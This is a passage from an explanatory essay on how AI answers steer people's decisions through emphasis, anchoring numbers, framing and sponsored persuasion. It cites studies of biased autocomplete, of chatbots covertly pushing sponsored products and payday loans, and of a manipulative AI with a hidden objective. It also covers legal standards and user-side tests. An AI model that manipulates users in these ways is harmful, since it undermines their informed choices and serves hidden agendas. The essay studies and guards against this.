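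AI can also influence what people emphasise in their own writing. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an assistant offered to complete their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and people's attitudes shifted towards that side. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which warnings did not reduce such an assistant's influence, and in which suggestions had more effect when offered during writing than when shown as fixed text. People who accept a suggestion for part of a sentence may come to see the whole idea as their own.

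### An AI estimate as an anchor

Experts also move towards numbers that AI systems give them. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. Researchers often measure the influence of such a number like this:

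weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who estimated 30 per cent alone and moved to 40 after seeing an AI estimate of 50 had covered 10 of the 20 points between the two estimates, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a similar weighted average to all the answers and found that the AI's number had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate. In about 7 per cent of cases, experts abandoned a correct judgment after seeing an inaccurate AI estimate. Overall, though, their accuracy improved.

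Equal weighting may be exactly right, although the researchers call it anchoring bias. In the weighted-average model used for the coat, a person should give their own estimate and someone else's the same weight if both are equally reliable and their errors are independent. The experts also relied more on the AI when they had little time, which could be sensible too, since hurrying makes their own estimates less reliable. A better test of bias would be to secretly add errors to some of the AI's numbers and check whether experts gave those numbers less weight.

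People don't seem to give AI numbers much more weight than human ones. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made forecasts and then revised them after seeing advice. They gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from a company's AI and 0.55 to advice from either a personal AI or a human expert. The margins of error were wide enough that chance could explain the difference.

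An AI's number may be harder to interpret than a charity's €50, however. A donor can guess that the charity would like €50, but if an AI system tells someone to offer €380,000 for a flat, the figure could come from recent sales, a calculation or just the usual pattern of such sentences. It could also come from the buyer. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that AI models are subject to anchoring in simulated price negotiations, though less so if they are trained to reason at length. A buyer who asks whether €400,000 is too much may therefore get an estimate that partly reflects their own question.

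### Answers with a sponsor

The largest effects come from systems that a company has told to sell something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people who often read e-books choose one to receive. They had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

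| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Share choosing one | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine: ranked near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot: shown first, neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot: told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot: told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot: told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

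The last column counts people who noticed no promotion as zero. Putting the sponsored books first made little difference to their share, while persuasive wording more than doubled it. The label and warning helped people identify promoted books but did not significantly reduce sales. The persuasion went beyond emphasis, so we can't attribute the whole effect to emphasis alone.

The shoppers may not have ended up with worse books, since the researchers had chosen the sponsored ones at random. People in all groups were about equally likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. But a few apparently liked their choice less once they knew how they had come to make it. After people learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and 1 point in the search group.

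Selling by emphasis can sound innocent. ProMarket describes an experiment in which some shopping assistants had instructions to steer customers. One assistant suggested "something that feels a little more premium" to a customer looking for a black T-shirt. It shifted the customer's attention from price to quality without making a false claim about the shirt.

### How the classifications apply

The first answer about the pill could mislead a reader even if everything in it is true. A woman who reads first that the pill cuts her risk by 30 per cent may infer that it suits someone like her. But if the system opens every answer about drugs this way, its choice of opening is no evidence about her own case. The same is true of a surgeon's choice to quote the survival rate if the surgeon would do so for any operation.

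The bypass account fits the persuasive bookshop better than it fits the pill example. The bookshop's customers saw every word, but most did not realise that the chatbot was promoting anything, which is close to what Susser and colleagues mean by hidden influence. The woman in the pill example can reason about all five facts, although she may not see how much their order affects her.

On Noggle's version of the trickery account, both answers about the pill may misdirect her, because they draw attention away from how much she minds the daily routine. But someone who doesn't mind taking a daily pill would be right to concentrate on the heart attacks. Whether the emphasis misleads can therefore depend on the reader, as it did with Ruth and Daniel and their cars.

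Some of these choices can be defended as unavoidable, because an answer has to put something first. But it doesn't need the words "just" and "a few", and a shop can sell books without telling its chatbot to push the sponsored ones.

### Whether anyone intends the effect

Deception in the strict sense, hidden influence as Susser and colleagues define it, and Noggle's 1996 account all require intention. Klenk's account depends only on whether the influencer cares if their method reveals reasons. Shi and colleagues go further and apply the term "dark pattern" to manipulative AI behaviour "whether intentional or emergent", because outsiders often can't tell which it is.

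Intention is easy to find when a company instructs a model to promote its sponsors. The company wants people to buy the sponsors' products and uses the chatbot to sell them, as the coat shop uses the tag.

At the other extreme, nobody may have intended the emphasis. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give too much weight to fake reviews. The summaries pick out themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews tend to resemble each other. This doesn't look like deception by Amazon, which has no obvious reason to want fake reviews to count for more, but a shopper could still complain that the summary is misleading. If Amazon accepted the finding and kept the summaries unchanged because they increased sales, it would be like the charity that leaves a misunderstanding uncorrected.

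Training choices usually fall between these cases. A developer that rewards answers people rate highly intends to make a product they like, not to make this woman refuse this pill. But if raters prefer answers that leave out bad news, the model may learn to leave it out. The developer is then like an employer who pays salespeople by commission and later finds that they exaggerate. The employer may be careless, but did not intend each exaggeration. The developer intends to mislead only if it made the training choices for that effect, or discovered the effect and kept it because it was useful.

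One way to judge whether the model itself could have the intention is to check whether its emphasis follows a goal. Suppose the system stresses muscle pain to people who fear pain and blood tests to people who hate needles, and they always refuse the pill as a result. Its behaviour would then be organised around getting people to refuse. Some philosophers would call that an intention, and others would say that intention also requires understanding or consciousness. There is much less reason to attribute a goal to a system that opens every answer with side effects, whoever is asking.

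Consumer law can often set aside whether anyone intended to mislead. *Soft Deception by Design*, a researcher's presentation on AI summaries of hotel reviews, describes the US Federal Trade Commission's test for deception. A practice must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision, and the test does not include intent. The presentation reports that the summaries made reviews sound more positive, most of all for poor hotels and those with few reviews. A guest who books a bad hotel because of such a summary has much the same complaint whether or not the distortion was intended.

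### One system and very many people

Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, say that more than a billion people use conversational AI each month. They studied how people ask it for judgments on personal matters, such as whether to leave a job or a relationship. They warn that if many people defer to the same few systems, the providers gain disproportionate influence and people's decisions may become more alike. They did not measure either effect.

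Habits of emphasis can have a larger net effect when the same AI system advises everyone. Suppose 1,000 doctors each advise 1,000 patients about the pill, and each doctor's habits of emphasis randomly raise or lower the share who accept it by 5 percentage points. The doctors' influences mostly cancel out, so the typical net effect is 5/√1,000, or about 0.16 points, which is roughly 1,600 of the million patients. If one AI system advises all of them and raises acceptance by 5 points, 50,000 more patients accept the pill.

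An individual patient is no worse off with an AI than with a doctor who has the same habit, but the effect on the population is different and may be hard to notice. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, three competing systems moved people's values in the same direction, but the advice those people wrote did not become detectably more alike. Comparing what users write could therefore miss a shared shift in their values.

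A shared system is also easier to examine and correct. A researcher can ask it the same question a thousand times with small changes, which would be impractical with a doctor, and its developer can then change how it answers everyone. This advantage shrinks if the system adapts its emphasis to each person's history, because outsiders then can't easily see what each person is shown, as with personalised donation amounts.

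### What developers and EU law require

In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI wrote that a model must not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and that steering could include "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". This wording identifies the problem clearly, but it would not obviously apply to a model that habitually emphasised some viewpoints over others without having an agenda. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

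Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, similarly rules out deception, including "false impressions intentionally created via technically true statements or selective framings". It also rules out techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass someone's rational agency", which is close to the bypass account. Claude may let compassion guide what it emphasises, as long as it doesn't mislead. The passage on false impressions covers only intentional ones, so it leaves the same gap as OpenAI's wording.

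Both documents are the companies' own standards, but the EU's AI Act is binding law. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The ban applies only if this leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

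The word "purposefully" seems to require intention, while "effect" seems not to. The European Commission's guidelines reduce this tension by including techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. Under the Act's recitals, a company need not have intended the harm. The guidelines exclude what they call lawful persuasion, which is open about its purpose and respects people's autonomy.

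The requirement of significant harm excludes most of the cases discussed so far. A customer who buys a better T-shirt than she needed loses only a few euros. An assistant that covertly steers someone in debt towards an expensive loan is much more likely to meet the requirement. The two answers about the pill are harder to judge. Missing a useful drug can be serious, but a court might well find that someone with all five facts can still make an informed decision. For small losses, the general law against misleading commercial practices is more likely to help.

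### Tests for an AI answer

A user can ask for the same considerations in the opposite order and see whether the decision still looks the same. If the pill seems attractive to the woman only when the heart attacks are mentioned first, her view isn't settled. But reversing the order can't reveal a fact that both answers omit, and it doesn't remove words such as "just". The experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that order is often the smaller part of the influence.

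A better test for bias is to ask mirrored questions, such as "Should I take this pill?" and "Should I refuse this pill?", in separate conversations and compare which facts the answers cover. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports a large test of this kind, using 6,644 sets of questions about high-stakes decisions. The researchers described the same probabilities to AI models as gains or as losses. The advice changed in 32.4 per cent of the sets, much more often than when they repeated the same wording. In nearly all of the sets where the advice changed, one of the two answers was "uncertain", and only 42 sets switched between yes and no.

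Putting the probabilities into a standard form before the model answered reduced such changes from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent. This suggests a simple precaution. A patient who has read that 90 per cent of people survive an operation can tell the system that 90 in 100 survive and 10 in 100 die. But comparing answers to mirrored questions can't reveal a bias that appears equally in both. If both answers give four reasons for the pill and one against, they match but may still be one-sided. Some differences between answers are also appropriate, since a person who asks about refusing may have a particular worry.

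A user can ask where a number came from, whom it describes and how old it is. It also helps to ask again in a new conversation without mentioning any figure, in case the system was repeating one the user had given. These questions can expose an invented number, although a model may give a plausible source for it. They can't show that a genuine number should have come first. For example, the "30 per cent" and the "90 in 100" in the answers about the pill would both come from the same medical trial, so checking the source wouldn't settle which to put first.

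Asking for a comparison table first can make AI assistants much less likely to recommend a sponsor's product. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) told AI travel assistants that certain airlines were sponsors. They then offered each assistant a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at $500 to $700 on a similar schedule. Ten freely available models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0 per cent. For two OpenAI models, it fell from 53 per cent to zero.

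A table presumably helps because it makes a large price difference easy to see. It would help less if the model left out some other way in which the sponsored option was worse. In another experiment by Maier and colleagues, a user in financial distress asked for help from an assistant instructed to promote payday lenders. The ten models promoted them in 958 of 1,000 trials. Maier and colleagues do not expect comparison tables to solve that problem, because someone who should not take out a payday loan gains little from comparing lenders.

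Software could also check answers for users. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface that highlights manipulative passages, explains the tactic and names the aim it may serve. They tested it with 488 people who asked for advice from an AI system with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw the explanations moved 78 per cent less towards that objective. The explanations had a far larger effect than the "Sponsored" label in the bookshop, perhaps because they told people what to distrust and why. But every participant talked to a manipulative system, so the result doesn't show whether the interface would also put people off good advice.

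Instead of starting from the answer, as these checks all do, a user can write down what matters most to them before asking, then see whether the answer has changed it. Rahman and colleagues recommend something similar to designers of systems that ask users about their values, because values stated just after a conversation may partly reflect it. The woman could note that she dreads heart attacks and hates blood tests, then check how much of the answer deals with either. This works less well for people who don't yet know what they want. A change of mind also isn't always a sign of manipulation, because she may have learned something from the answer that gave her a good reason to reconsider.
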